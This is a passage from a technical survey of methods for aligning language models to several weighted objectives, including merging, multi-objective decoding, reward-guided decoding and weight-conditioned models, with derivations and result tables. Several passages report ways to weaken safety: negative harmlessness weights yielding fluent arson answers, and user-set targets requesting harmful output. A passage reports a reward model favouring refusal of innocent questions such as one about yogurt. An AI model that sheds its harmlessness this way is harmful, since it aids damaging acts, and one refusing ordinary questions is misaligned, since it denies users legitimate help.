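Other researchers have reused the preference data as a benchmark. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) treats the six preferences as six users. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that at least one of these users disagreed with the others on every response pair, compared with 49 percent of pairs for five human annotators comparing summaries of Reddit posts. They attribute the difference to the opposing preferences built into the data, and warn that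 results from it may not carry over to real applications. The simulated users are also perfectly consistent, unlike real people.

These features make personalisation look more useful than it may be in practice. Dong and colleagues compared personalised reward models with an ordinary one that did not account for who was asking. The personalised models improved accuracy most on the data from Personalized Soups and helped little on the Reddit summaries, where people agreed more often.

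They also found that fine-tuning a general reward model on individual users' preferences made it worse at recognising safe and well-reasoned responses, with losses of up to 20 percent. The original experiments did not measure this effect. Training on the Personalized Soups data caused substantial losses, but training on the Reddit data changed little. They tested only reward models, so their results do not show whether merged policies have the same problem.

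Zollo et al. (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, raise what seems to be the opposite objection, that language models playing users with given attributes have more uniform preferences than people do. The two criticisms are compatible because the eight types of user disagree sharply along three chosen dimensions but differ in no other way. Two real people who both ask for concise, friendly, expert answers could still disagree about which of two such answers is better.

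Personalized Soups also simplifies by giving each expert an equal share. When Shen and colleagues inferred the merging coefficients from 100 choices per simulated user, the tailored merge beat an equal merge of all the experts in 92 percent of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 77 percent for image captions and 64 percent for stories. Ten choices were enough for some improvement. However, their equal merges combined 16 to 29 experts, many of which may have been irrelevant to a given user. Personalized Soups merges only the three that the user asked for, so tailoring the coefficients would probably help less.

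*Spectral Souping* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier merging techniques as largely heuristic and learns the mixing coefficients while the user interacts with the model. These coefficients can be negative, which moves the model away from what an expert has learned. In principle, a friendly expert with a negative coefficient might partly substitute for an unfriendly one, although the method's theoretical guarantee is weaker when coefficients are negative.

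## Combining models or rewards while the text is generated

Merging fixes the mix of experts before generation starts, and its effect on the text is hard to predict because a model's parameters have no simple relation to the rewards. Another option is to combine the experts' predictions during decoding, the process of generating a response one token at a time. These predictions are probabilities, which do have a simple relation to the rewards. The preference weights can then change from one response to the next without any training or merging. The experts can have different architectures as long as they share a vocabulary of tokens, but every expert has to run for every token.

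Some of these methods combine several trained language models. Others leave a large model unchanged and steer it with a small reward model that scores unfinished text.

### Multi-objective decoding

Multi-objective decoding (MOD), which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines language models that were each trained for one objective. At each step, every model computes the probability of each possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. MOD multiplies the logarithms of these probabilities by the user's weight for that model's objective, adds up the results for each token and appends the token with the highest total to the text.

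Adding weighted log-probabilities gives a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities, which is the right average for models trained with a KL penalty. An ideal expert for objective *i* follows the MORLHF formula with a single reward, so its probability for a response is the reference model's probability times exp(*r<sub>i</sub>*/β), divided by *Z<sub>i</sub>(x)*.

Raising each expert's probability to the power of its preference weight and multiplying the results gives

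$$\prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{w_i} = \frac{1}{\prod_i Z_i(x)^{w_i}}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{w_1 + \dots + w_n}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{w \cdot r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The preference weights sum to one, so the reference model's probability appears once. The fraction in front is the same for every response to a prompt. Rescaling the product to sum to one therefore gives the MORLHF optimum for *w*, without further training or a reward model.

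This explains why, in the example with three possible answers, averaging the experts' logits gave the MORLHF optimum for equal preference weights, while averaging their probabilities did not.

| Response | Informativeness expert | Concision expert | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Middling | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
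| Brief | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Before rescaling, the geometric means are 0.21, 0.35 and 0.21. A geometric mean is low whenever either expert gives an answer a low probability, so it is highest for the answer to which both give a reasonable probability.

The derivation depends on the KL penalty, which prevents an expert from dropping any response entirely. Suppose there is no penalty and there are four possible answers. One expert always gives answer 1 and the other always gives answer 2. Of the remaining two answers, one scores 0.5 on both objectives and the other scores 0, but the experts never produce these answers, so they can't be used to tell which is the good compromise. Shi and colleagues proved that any method relying only on the experts, including merging, can fail in this way if the training penalty lets an expert drop a response entirely.

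### Two approximations

The derivation applies to whole responses, but MOD chooses one token at a time. It can therefore choose an opening to which both experts give high probability but which they would continue differently. Suppose both experts begin with opening A 60 percent of the time and opening B 40 percent of the time. A has two possible endings. The first expert chooses one of them 90 percent of the time, and the second expert chooses the other 90 percent of the time. After B, both always choose the same ending. MOD picks A, since 0.6 is more than 0.4. But the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities is 0.18 for each response beginning with A and 0.40 for the response beginning with B. After rescaling, the optimal policy gives the B response 53 percent of the time and each A response 24 percent.

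Beam search, which keeps several partial texts and compares them later, would find the B response here. Shi and colleagues included it in their algorithm but kept only one partial text in their main experiments. Because MOD always takes the top token, it also doesn't define a distribution to sample from, so they could not measure how far its responses had moved from the reference model.

The other approximation is to treat the trained experts as ideal. Shi and colleagues proved a bound on the resulting loss. Suppose each expert's log-probability for every response is within *L* of the ideal expert's, and the reference model's KL divergence from each trained or ideal expert is at most *C*. The combined policy's KL divergence from the optimum is then at most 2*e<sup>C</sup>L*. This bound grows exponentially with *C*. For *L* = 0.1, it is 0.54 when *C* is 1 and about 30 when *C* is 5, which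 guarantees almost nothing. *L* also has to cover the response on which an expert's error is largest, and the bound excludes any error from choosing token by token.

### How well MOD works

Shi and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B experts with PPO and scored the outputs with reward models. On Reddit summaries, with rewards for quality and faithfulness, MOD's Pareto front was generally better than those of Rewarded Soups and MORLHF. On the general assistant task, MOD beat Rewarded Soups on every pairing of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, but did worse than MORLHF on the pairing of harmlessness and humour. In theory, MOD and MORLHF have the same optimum, so differences between them come from imperfect training and MOD's approximations.

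With all three objectives weighted equally, MOD's weighted total was 12.8 percent higher than that of Rewarded Soups. The percentage means little by itself, because reward scores have no natural zero. Adding one point to every score would not change any ranking, but it would reduce the lead to 3.6 percent. Rewarded Soups was ahead at three of the ten mixed settings tested, all three of which gave helpfulness a weight of at least 0.4. The table shows half of the settings, and its last column gives the highest weighted total of any single expert, calculated from that expert's scores on the three objectives.

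| Helpfulness / harmlessness / humour | MOD | Rewarded Soups | Best single expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 / 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.05 |
| 0.2 / 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| 0.4 / 0.4 / 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 / 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

At all ten settings, some single expert had a higher weighted total reward than either combination, much as Shen and colleagues later found for merged captioning models. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the objective also rewards staying close to the reference model, and experts that pull in different directions partly cancel out. But it makes beating Rewarded Soups an easy test, since a user who cared only about weighted reward would have done better to pick one expert.

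Shi and colleagues tested MOD on HelpSteer with deliberately undertrained experts. They stopped DPO early on models for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, then combined them with equal weighting. MOD averaged 59.5 over five qualities, compared with 57.8 for merging and 59.0 for the best expert. With a different training penalty, MOD still beat merging, by 56.0 to 54.4, but the best expert scored higher, at 57.2.

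MOD can also combine models of different sizes, which merging cannot do. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and the other on general feedback. The table lists the weights in that order, and lower toxicity is better.

| Model | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model (7B) | 49.1 | 33.0 | 41.7 | 5.0 |
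| Safety model (13B) | 48.3 | 45.5 | 26.2 | 0 |
| General model (13B) | 49.4 | 49.5 | 27.4 | 1.1 |
| MOD, 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.34 | 55.7 | 48.5 | 22.0 | 0.01 |
| MOD, 0.57 / 0.10 / 0.33 | 55.0 | 49.0 | 35.4 | 0.63 |
| MOD, 0.75 / 0.10 / 0.15 | 53.0 | 44.0 | 45.1 | 0.58 |

The last combination beat the coding model on every measure, including coding. But a combination with nearly equal weights scored lower on coding than any of the three models alone. The optimality proof does not cover this experiment, because the models had different starting points and the coding model was trained to imitate examples, without an explicit reward or KL penalty.

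The weights can be negative as long as they sum to one. Shi and colleagues combined a helpfulness expert with a harmlessness expert and lowered the weight on harmlessness from 0 to −4. The harmlessness score dropped from −8.3 to −14.9, and the model gave fluent, enthusiastic answers to a question about arson. A merged model with the same weights repeated a single word. A service that let users set the weights would need to forbid negative values, because a model trained to be harmless also contains the information needed to do the opposite.

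Users who can choose any weights may still struggle to find good ones. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who thinks helpfulness matters three times as much as harmlessness may dislike the behaviour that weights of 0.75 and 0.25 produce. The paper proposes a short menu of presets, with an algorithm that selects a few sets of weights so that every possible user has a nearly optimal option. This works because a policy trained for one weighted sum is also nearly optimal for similar ones. In tests that included MOD, these menus generally came closer to optimal than evenly spaced or random menus of the same size.

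### Steering a frozen model with a small reward model

MOD still requires a trained expert for each objective, which takes a lot of compute if the experts are large. Shi and colleagues describe a variant that reduces this compute by training only small experts. For each token, it multiplies the large model's probability by the small experts' combined probability and divides by the small model's probability before training. The ratio of the two small-model probabilities captures what training changed, and multiplying by it applies that change to the large model.

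Reward-guided decoding uses the same principle with a reward model in place of the experts. In theory, it only has to multiply the frozen model's probability for each response by *e* to the power *w · r*/β. But an ordinary reward model scores finished responses, whereas decoding chooses one token at a time. The model's scores for partial text are unreliable because it was trained only on complete responses, and finishing the response for every candidate token is slow. In tests reported in *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024), Transfer-Q, which writes a short continuation for each of ten candidates, took 131 seconds to generate 128 tokens.

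GenARM took 7 seconds, because its reward model scores every possible next token in one pass. This reward model is itself a language model, π<sub>r</sub>, and the reward for a response is its log-probability:

$$r(x,y) = \log \pi_r(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *y<sub>t</sub>* is the token at position *t* and *y<sub><t</sub>* is the text before it. Training uses ordinary comparisons and the Bradley-Terry formula, so only whole responses are labelled and the model has to spread the credit over individual tokens. In one example, a reward model trained for harmlessness gave high scores to "respect" and "kind" and low scores to "ignore" and "cruel".

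Requiring the reward to be a log-probability loses nothing in principle because, as with DPO, any reward function can be rewritten in this form up to a harmless constant for each prompt. With several objectives, GenARM trains one reward model for each and chooses tokens from

$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \prod_i \pi_{r_i}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{w_i/\beta}$$

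where π<sub>base</sub> is the frozen model. Like MOD, this makes a whole-response formula into a token-by-token rule, so it has the same weakness when an attractive opening leads to disagreement.

When GenARM and DPO were compared on a single objective, GPT-4 rated GenARM's response better on 48 percent of 300 prompts and DPO's better on 45 percent, so guidance during decoding roughly matched training. Guiding a 70-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model closed more than 70 percent of the gap between the larger model and its DPO-trained version. With helpfulness and harmlessness as separate objectives, GenARM produced a better Pareto front than Rewarded Soups and one similar to MORLHF's. Xu and colleagues obtained this front by letting the harmlessness coefficient rise to 5 while keeping the helpfulness coefficient at or below 1. Using a user's preference weights directly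 as the coefficients might therefore give a poor balance.

### PARM: one reward model for all preference weights

Lee and colleagues object that MOD forms its compromises by a rule instead of optimising them in training. The same is true of GenARM, whose reward models are trained separately and may conflict when combined. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces these with a single reward model that takes the preference weights as an input and still guides a frozen language model token by token.

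PARM uses a low-rank adapter that depends on the user's preference weights. It inserts a small square matrix *W* between the adapter's two thin matrices, giving *BWA* instead of *BA*. In the experiments, *W* had two blocks of 4 × 4 numbers. One was the same for everyone and captured what the objectives have in common. The other was a linear function of the preference weights, so a user's priorities changed only 16 numbers for each adapted matrix. When Lin and colleagues removed the shared block and made the other one larger, hypervolume fell from 113 to 104.

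Each step of PARM's training draws random preference weights, builds the matching adapter, computes a comparison loss for each objective, and minimises the weighted sum of these losses. This resembles DPO loss weighting, so in principle it averages raters' votes instead of adding rewards. GenARM adds the rewards, which is closer to the MORLHF formula. PARM nevertheless performed better in the experiments. The table shows helpfulness and harmlessness results, scored by reward models at eleven settings of the preference weights. The last column gives the average weighted total over those settings.

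| Model writing the text | Method | Hypervolume | Average weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Rewarded Soups | 69.8 | 1.40 |
| Alpaca-7B | MOD | 90.0 | 2.15 |
| Alpaca-7B | GenARM | 99.3 | 0.80 |
| Alpaca-7B | PARM | 113.4 | 2.59 |
| Alpaca-65B | MOD with 7B experts | 96.6 | 2.94 |
| Alpaca-65B | GenARM, 7B reward models | 114.8 | 1.81 |
| Alpaca-65B | PARM, 7B reward model | 121.7 | 3.46 |

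GenARM's results show why both measures are needed. Its hypervolume indicates that it could reach good trade-offs, but a user's preference weights often failed to select the right one. Lin and colleagues attribute this failure to training the reward models separately. Scale may also have contributed, because their comparison used the preference weights as coefficients without the extra emphasis on harmlessness that GenARM's developers had used.

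PARM's lead was larger with three objectives. When a 1.1-billion-parameter reward model guided LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, hypervolume reached 82, compared with 44 for GenARM and 43 for MOD with small experts. One example in the paper shows how the weights changed the response to a request for help committing insurance fraud undetected. The model listed ways to commit fraud when all the weight was on helpfulness, and refused when it was all on harmlessness. With equal weights, it explained how to avoid getting caught, but its advice was to file accurate claims with valid documents.

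In *UniARM*, a successor to PARM, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) argue that PARM's way of using the preference weights can mix up what the objectives share with what is specific to each. Their reward model computes one set of features for everyone, then uses the preference weights to scale and shift them. They report a hypervolume 18.5 percent higher on the safety task and an average weighted total 30.2 percent higher. These gains may not come entirely from the new adapter, because they also added a training loss based on which response has the higher weighted total. This loss takes into account the size of each reward, not just which response each objective favours.

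### Guarding the objective that does worst

All these methods need preference weights, which a developer may not have. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for such cases, robust multi-objective decoding (RMOD), which aims to avoid doing badly on any objective. In the paper's main experiments, the reference model writes 16 possible continuations of 16 tokens each. For each objective, a value function predicts the reward the response would get if the reference model completed it from each continuation. RMOD finds the preference weights that make the predicted rewards worst overall, picks the continuation with the highest weighted total, and repeats.

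Formally, this is a game between the policy and an opponent who chooses the weights:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{w}\; \lambda\, w \cdot V(\pi) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

*V(π)* is the list of predicted rewards, and λ plays the role of 1/β. The order of the two players doesn't affect the result, so the opponent can go first. The policy's best reply to any *w* is then the MORLHF formula, with *V* in place of the rewards. This leaves only one number per objective to find, which is a convex problem that simple iteration can solve. A high λ puts nearly all the weight on the worst objective, while a low λ spreads it almost evenly.

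In the example with thorough, middling and brief answers, the two objectives are symmetrical, so the opponent chooses equal weights and the policy is the same as before. Suppose the concision reward model scores every answer half a point lower. The MORLHF optimum for equal weights doesn't change, because adding a constant to a reward has no effect on it. With λ = 1, RMOD's opponent raises the weight on concision to 0.73, and the share of brief answers rises from 27 to 41 percent. The expected rewards are then equal, at 0.96 each. This is what RMOD is meant to do, but comparisons between responses don't determine such constants. If the reward models learned only from comparisons, the objective that looks worst may just be the one whose reward model gives the lowest scores.

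Son and colleagues tested RMOD with Gemma-2-2B on helpfulness and harmlessness. A response won if the lower of its two scores was higher than the lower of the two scores for the reference model's response. When GPT-4o scored the responses, RMOD won 59.1 percent of the time, compared with 57.6 percent for the same decoding method with equal weights. Even on the full set of 1,024 test prompts, this gap could easily be chance. The advantage was clearer when the reward models scored the responses, but RMOD's value functions had learned to predict those same rewards. With up to ten objectives, such as autonomy and compassion, RMOD consistently beat equal weighting on the lowest-scoring objective, though both methods did worse as the number of objectives grew.

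## One model that takes the preference weights as input

A language model can also take the preference weights as input itself, as PARM's reward model does, and then needs no second model to guide it. During training, this weight-conditioned model sees many different preference weights *w* and receives a reward for following each of them. Leaving out the KL penalty, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, w)}\left[\, w \cdot r(x,y) \,\right]$$

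where *p* is the distribution from which training draws the preference weights. Afterwards, users supply their own preference weights with the prompt, and a single copy of the model writes the answer.

The main argument for this approach is that it trains the compromises directly, unlike merging experts or blending their predictions. During training, a weight-conditioned model generates answers for mixed preferences and the reward models score them, so training can correct a compromise that works badly. The model can also use what it learned at one weight setting at another, whereas separate training runs each start again.

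The idea of conditioning one model on preference weights is older than language models, and Lee and colleagues trace it to multi-objective reinforcement learning. Some researchers in that field still preferred a collection of separate policies, because conditioning becomes harder as the numbers of situations and objectives grow. Instruction-following language models have an advantage because they already respond to preferences in a prompt.

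### Target scores in the prompt: Rewards-in-Context

*Rewards-in-Context* (RiC; Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) puts target scores in the prompt and trains the model to write answers that would receive those scores. It does not use reinforcement learning.

Training begins with an existing dataset of prompts and answers. The reward models score every answer, the developers add those scores to the corresponding prompt, and ordinary supervised training teaches the model to reproduce the answer. Bad answers are useful because they show the model what low scores mean.

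Few answers in the dataset score well on several objectives at once, so the model then generates more of them. It answers 20,000 prompts with the target set to the maximum on every objective but one, which gets a random value. Training continues on the generated and original answers that score above the 70th percentile on at least one objective.

When someone uses the model, RiC converts their preference weights into target scores with a formula. It sets the target to the maximum for any objective with at least an average share of the weight, and lowers the other targets in proportion to their weights. Under a linear rule, a weight of 0.5 would give a target halfway up the range. The table compares the two rules for two objectives whose scores run from −2 to 2.

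| Preference weights | Targets, linear rule | Targets, RiC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 1.2 and −1.2 | 2 and −0.4 |
| 1 / 0 | 2 and −2 | 2 and −2 |

The linear rule sets middling targets for someone who cares equally about both objectives, and it did worse than RiC's rule in the experiments. Yang and colleagues based RiC's rule on an optimisation problem, but the problem's exact solution in this case gives every user the same targets, so they adjusted the rule to depend on the preference weights.

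With LLaMA-2-7B, RiC achieved better Pareto fronts than MORLHF and Rewarded Soups, and it used about a tenth of MORLHF's computing time. The tests paired helpfulness with harmlessness and with humour, and the quality of Reddit summaries with their faithfulness. RiC's large lead on summaries may partly reflect different starting points. The original LLaMA-2 was already faithful to the posts, and the supervised training before both rival methods made it less faithful.

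*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) objects that RiC has no explicit step for improving the policy. RiC imitates answers with known scores, and can surpass them only if the model extrapolates well to higher targets. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that malicious users could set the target scores to request harmful answers.

### Scaling factors inside the adapters: Panacea

Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, put the preference weights into the model's low-rank adapters instead of its prompt. With *n* objectives, each adapted matrix becomes

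$$W = W_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top + s \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, u_{k+i} v_{k+i}^\top$$

where *W*<sub>0</sub> is the original matrix and each *uv*<sup>⊤</sup> is a simple matrix built from two vectors. The first sum has eight terms (*k* = 8) and is the same for everyone. The second has one term per objective, which the user's preference weight scales up or down.

Each matrix also learns its own factor *s* to scale the preference weights. The shared scaling factors σ were commonly between 0.00001 and 0.01, so an unscaled preference weight of 0.5 could overwhelm them. Every fixed value of *s* tried over a similar range gave a much worse front. Training draws new preference weights for each batch and works with PPO, DPO or supervised learning.

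Because preference weights sum to one, Panacea's parameters at any setting are exactly the weighted average of its parameters at the single-objective settings. Panacea is therefore a kind of merging and, like other merging methods, can only produce averages of the single-objective parameters. But it also trains on mixtures of objectives, so it can find single-objective parameters whose averages work well.

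On BeaverTails, with a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B and RLHF, Panacea's hypervolume was 915, compared with 517 for Rewarded Soups. Its front was also better than that of 11 separately trained models, which Zhong and colleagues suggest is because learning about one objective helped with the other. With DPO, Panacea scored only slightly higher than Rewarded Soups (0.322 to 0.319) on a measure of how accurately the models ranked labelled pairs. In a test with ten objectives, including humour, formality and sycophancy, Panacea scored 0.12 and Rewarded Soups 0.01, but this test measured how well the models predicted sample answers rather than the quality of the answers they wrote.

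Lee and colleagues found the reverse order, with Panacea having a lower hypervolume than Rewarded Soups in all three of their tests. They wrote their own version of Panacea because they had no code that would run in their setting, so the difference may be due to the implementation.

### Preference weights as text: MO-ODPO and MOC

Writing the preference weights into the prompt requires no change to the model. Lee and colleagues describe MO-ODPO (2025) as adding random preference weights to a prompt and having the model write two answers. The answer with the higher weighted total counts as preferred, and an ordinary DPO update follows.

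The update depends only on which answer has the higher weighted total, not on the size of the difference. Suppose one answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and the other scores 0.4 and 0.6. The first answer has the higher total whenever the preference weight on helpfulness is above 0.43, so the model learns to prefer different answers for users with different weights. If the scores were instead 0.7 and 0.6 against 0.5 and 0.5, the first answer would have the higher total for every user, and the model would learn nothing about the trade-off from that pair.

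MO-ODPO therefore depends on a starting model whose answers already vary along both objectives. When Lee and colleagues tried it with adapters on LLaMA-2-7B, changing the preference weights hardly affected the results. They attribute this failure to their set-up rather than the method, because the original work had reported a well-spread Pareto front after training all the parameters of a larger model for longer.

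Multi-Objective Control (MOC), from He and colleagues, also puts the preference weights in the prompt but trains with PPO. The training aims to raise the weighted total of the rewards and to bring the average rewards close to the weights. For example, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 should give average rewards near 0.8 and 0.2. MOC adds a penalty when the mean squared difference exceeds a threshold.

The aim is to make behaviour follow the preference weights closely, even if this lowers the reward somewhat. But reward models have no common scale, so 0.2 may be a poor score from one and excellent from another. The penalty can also discourage scores above 0.2 on the less important objective, even when they wouldn't lower the score on the other.

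Multiple-gradient descent sets the balance between the two goals at each step. Computing this balance exactly would require a separate gradient for each objective, so MOC approximates it from PPO's advantages, which are already available. With a low-rank adapter and the model loaded in 8-bit precision, He and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on one A6000 GPU.

For humour and helpfulness, hypervolume was 14.2 for MOC, 6.8 for MORLHF and 6.7 for RiC. For harmlessness and helpfulness, it was 10.2 for MOC, 9.0 for MORLHF and 9.3 for RiC. MORLHF was at a disadvantage because it had models at only five settings, while MOC had results at eleven. The rewards of MOC and MORLHF followed the order of the preference weights perfectly, while RiC's rank correlations were 0.78 and 0.91. MOC also beat RiC in most cases at preference weights between those in its training set.

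Another option is to convert the preference weights to a vector and add it to the model's last internal state, just before the model predicts the next token, as *Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does. During training, a small network produces the weights from the prompt, so they depend on the question and not on who is asking.

### MAESTRO: choosing which preference weights to train on

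During training, RiC, Panacea, MO-ODPO and MOC all take their preference weights from a fixed distribution or from existing data. Lee and colleagues argue that this serves some users poorly. Their method, MAESTRO, changes the distribution as training proceeds.

A good average can hide poor results for a minority of preference weights. Suppose 10 percent of the training weights fall in a region where good answers are hard to find. A change to the model that gains one point everywhere else and loses one point in that region raises the average by 0.8, so training will favour it.

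Developers could train more on the difficult region, but they don't know in advance where it is. They usually draw random preference weights from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters α control the spread. With two objectives, (1, 1) makes every split equally likely, (5, 5) favours even splits and (0.5, 0.5) favours extremes. Of these three, (5, 5) worked best on HH-RLHF for harmlessness against helpfulness, but worst for humour against helpfulness, where the Pareto front collapsed. The best α also differed between benchmarks in earlier experiments with MO-ODPO.

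MAESTRO turns the choice of α into a game:

$$\max_{\theta}\, \min_{\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[J_w(\pi_\theta)\big]$$

Here *J<sub>w</sub>* is the model's average weighted total at preference weights *w*, and θ stands for its parameters. The model is trained to raise the total. An adversary, which is just an update rule for α, lowers it by moving training towards the preference weights that the model serves worst. Each prompt opens with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective. Training starts from α = (1, 1) and repeats five steps:

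1. Draw eight prompts and eight sets of preference weights from the current distribution, and have the model answer.
2. Compare each answer with the other seven on every objective. This gives a score between 0 and 1 per objective. Add up the scores, multiplied by the preference weights for that answer, to get a total *R*.
3. Adjust α so that preference weights with below-average totals become more likely.
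4. Draw 64 prompts, with preference weights from the new distribution, and have the model answer.
5. Update the model with PPO, using the weighted sum of the original rewards.

The comparison in step 2 prevents the reward with the largest scale from controlling the adversary. Step 3 uses the formula

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i\, e^{-\eta g_i}, \qquad g_i = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} \big(R_j - \bar{R}\big)\, \frac{\partial \log p_\alpha(w_j)}{\partial \alpha_i}$$

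where η is the step size and *R̄* is the average total. For example, suppose four of the eight draws are even splits with totals of 0.4. The other four have totals of 0.6, two with preference weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and two with the reverse. With η = 0.1, both parameters rise from 1 to about 1.003, which makes even splits slightly more common. Many such steps can change the distribution substantially.

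The adversary chooses a distribution over preference weights, which spreads training over a neighbourhood. If it picked the single worst set of weights each time, training would improve the model only at that point, and the target would jump whenever another point became the worst. Lee and colleagues limit each of the distribution's parameters to between 0.001 and 100, which stops the distribution from shrinking to a point.

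One weakness is that the adversary favours preferences by how low their totals are rather than by how much they could rise. Some preferences have lower totals even when the model serves them as well as possible. In the first section's table of five models, the best available total is 7.4 for each of the two users with strong preferences but only 6.0 for the user with equal preferences. MAESTRO would keep favouring the user with equal preferences even if all three already had their best model. This may still help in practice, because compromises between conflicting objectives are often hard to learn.

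### How MAESTRO compared

Lee and colleagues used LLaMA-2-7B for every method. The table gives their BeaverTails results, averaged over five runs. The "lowest total" is a method's lowest weighted total across eleven settings.

| Method | Hypervolume, harmless–helpful | Lowest total | Hypervolume, humour–helpful | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.8 | 0.29 | 5.5 | 0.35 |
| Bone Soups | 9.5 | 0.41 | 7.0 | 0.67 |
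| RiC | 6.6 | 0.02 | 4.5 | −0.05 |
| Panacea | 7.7 | 0.32 | 4.5 | 0.20 |
| MAESTRO | 10.6 | 0.76 | 8.9 | 1.08 |

MAESTRO also matched or beat MORLHF's fronts, and it took the least compute to train. Lee and colleagues describe it as level with Bone Soups on the trade-off between humour and helpfulness, although its hypervolumes were clearly higher. They ran Bone Soups, which merges experts trained on mixtures of rewards, without its final extrapolation step. The released Bone Soups code tuned that step on data that overlapped with the training set.

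The preference weights changed the model's answers. When asked which animals one could hunt for fun, the model listed some if all the weight was on helpfulness. With equal weights, it added advice about regulations and licences, and with all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

The adversary accounts for only part of MAESTRO's lead. On HH-RLHF, training with a fixed (5, 5) distribution covered the same range of trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness, though with slightly worse results throughout. The adversary helped much more with the trade-off between humour and helpfulness, where none of the three fixed distributions covered the whole front.

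The best methods performed about equally on summarisation. MAESTRO's hypervolume was 1.48 and Bone Soups' was 1.47, and Bone Soups did better at its worst setting. The two rewards, for summary quality and faithfulness, agreed on which of two summaries was better 44 percent of the time, close to chance. The harmlessness and helpfulness rewards conflicted much more, agreeing only 26 percent of the time. With a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO's answers were nearly identical across settings, and even MORLHF's varied only slightly.

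Lee and colleagues rescored the harmlessness and helpfulness answers with reward models that no method had used in training, to check that the methods had not just exploited flaws in their own reward models. MAESTRO stayed ahead, while RiC's front collapsed. Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to RiC's training, which teaches the model to reproduce particular reward models' scores.

The same check showed that the original harmlessness reward model gave high scores for refusing innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. This flaw affected every method on HH-RLHF. BeaverTails is a fairer test because its prompts are harmful enough for refusal to make sense.

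### Can one network be best at every setting?

Li, Du and colleagues (2026) object in *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* that a single model for all preferences handles every preference passably but none especially well. An update that helps users with one set of preference weights can harm users with another, because both depend on the same parameters. A model trained only for equal weights doesn't have this problem.

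The existing proofs don't resolve the objection. Zhong and colleagues proved that Panacea recovers the whole Pareto front, but they assumed that the model can reach the highest possible total at every setting, which is the point in dispute. Lee and colleagues proved that a model close to the highest possible total at every setting is also close to the best solution of MAESTRO's game, but this result applies only if such a model exists.

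MAESTRO's results against MORLHF suggest that one 7-billion-parameter model can handle two objectives. However, another experiment by Lee and colleagues hints that the model doesn't fully distinguish between users with different preferences. A model that ignored the preference weights in its prompt would, on average, receive each of two rewards at half strength, which would in effect double the KL penalty. If MAESTRO's model partly ignores the weights, weakening the penalty should help, and the fronts did improve when the researchers weakened it. But those runs also raised a separate limit on how far the model could move from the reference model, which may explain some of the gain.

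Li and colleagues' alternative, Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts (HoE), adds specialised parts to a shared model. It takes existing single-objective experts, subtracts the original model's parameters from each, and compresses the difference into a low-rank adapter. It then merges the experts to make further adapters for particular compromises between objectives, such as weighting them equally. The merging adjusts each parameter individually, strengthening changes that help all the objectives and suppressing those that conflict.

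Small networks called routers then set how much each adapter contributes. A router takes the model's internal state as input, so the mixture can change from one word to the next. Each router is trained for one set of preference weights while the adapters stay frozen. For a new user, HoE combines the adapters and routers whose preference weights are closest to the user's. For example, weights of (0.6, 0.4) are halfway between those of the specialists for (0.5, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.3). HoE still averages, but between specialists whose preference weights are much closer together than in Rewarded Soups.

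The routers' training also uses Tchebycheff scalarisation instead of the weighted sum. Each objective's shortfall from an ideal score is multiplied by its preference weight, and the routers are trained to reduce the largest result. This can reach trade-offs that no weighted sum selects. In the first section's table, it selects model C when the ideal scores are 9 and the weights are 0.35 on thoroughness and 0.65 on brevity.

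HoE needs few specialists. Li and colleagues used three adapters for two objectives and six adapters for five objectives, with one router in each case. On HelpSteer's five objectives with equal weights, HoE averaged 62.1, compared with 61.1 for RiC, 60.0 for MOD and 58.2 for Rewarded Soups. It also beat Rewarded Soups and MOD in all seven two-objective tests, and RiC in five of them.

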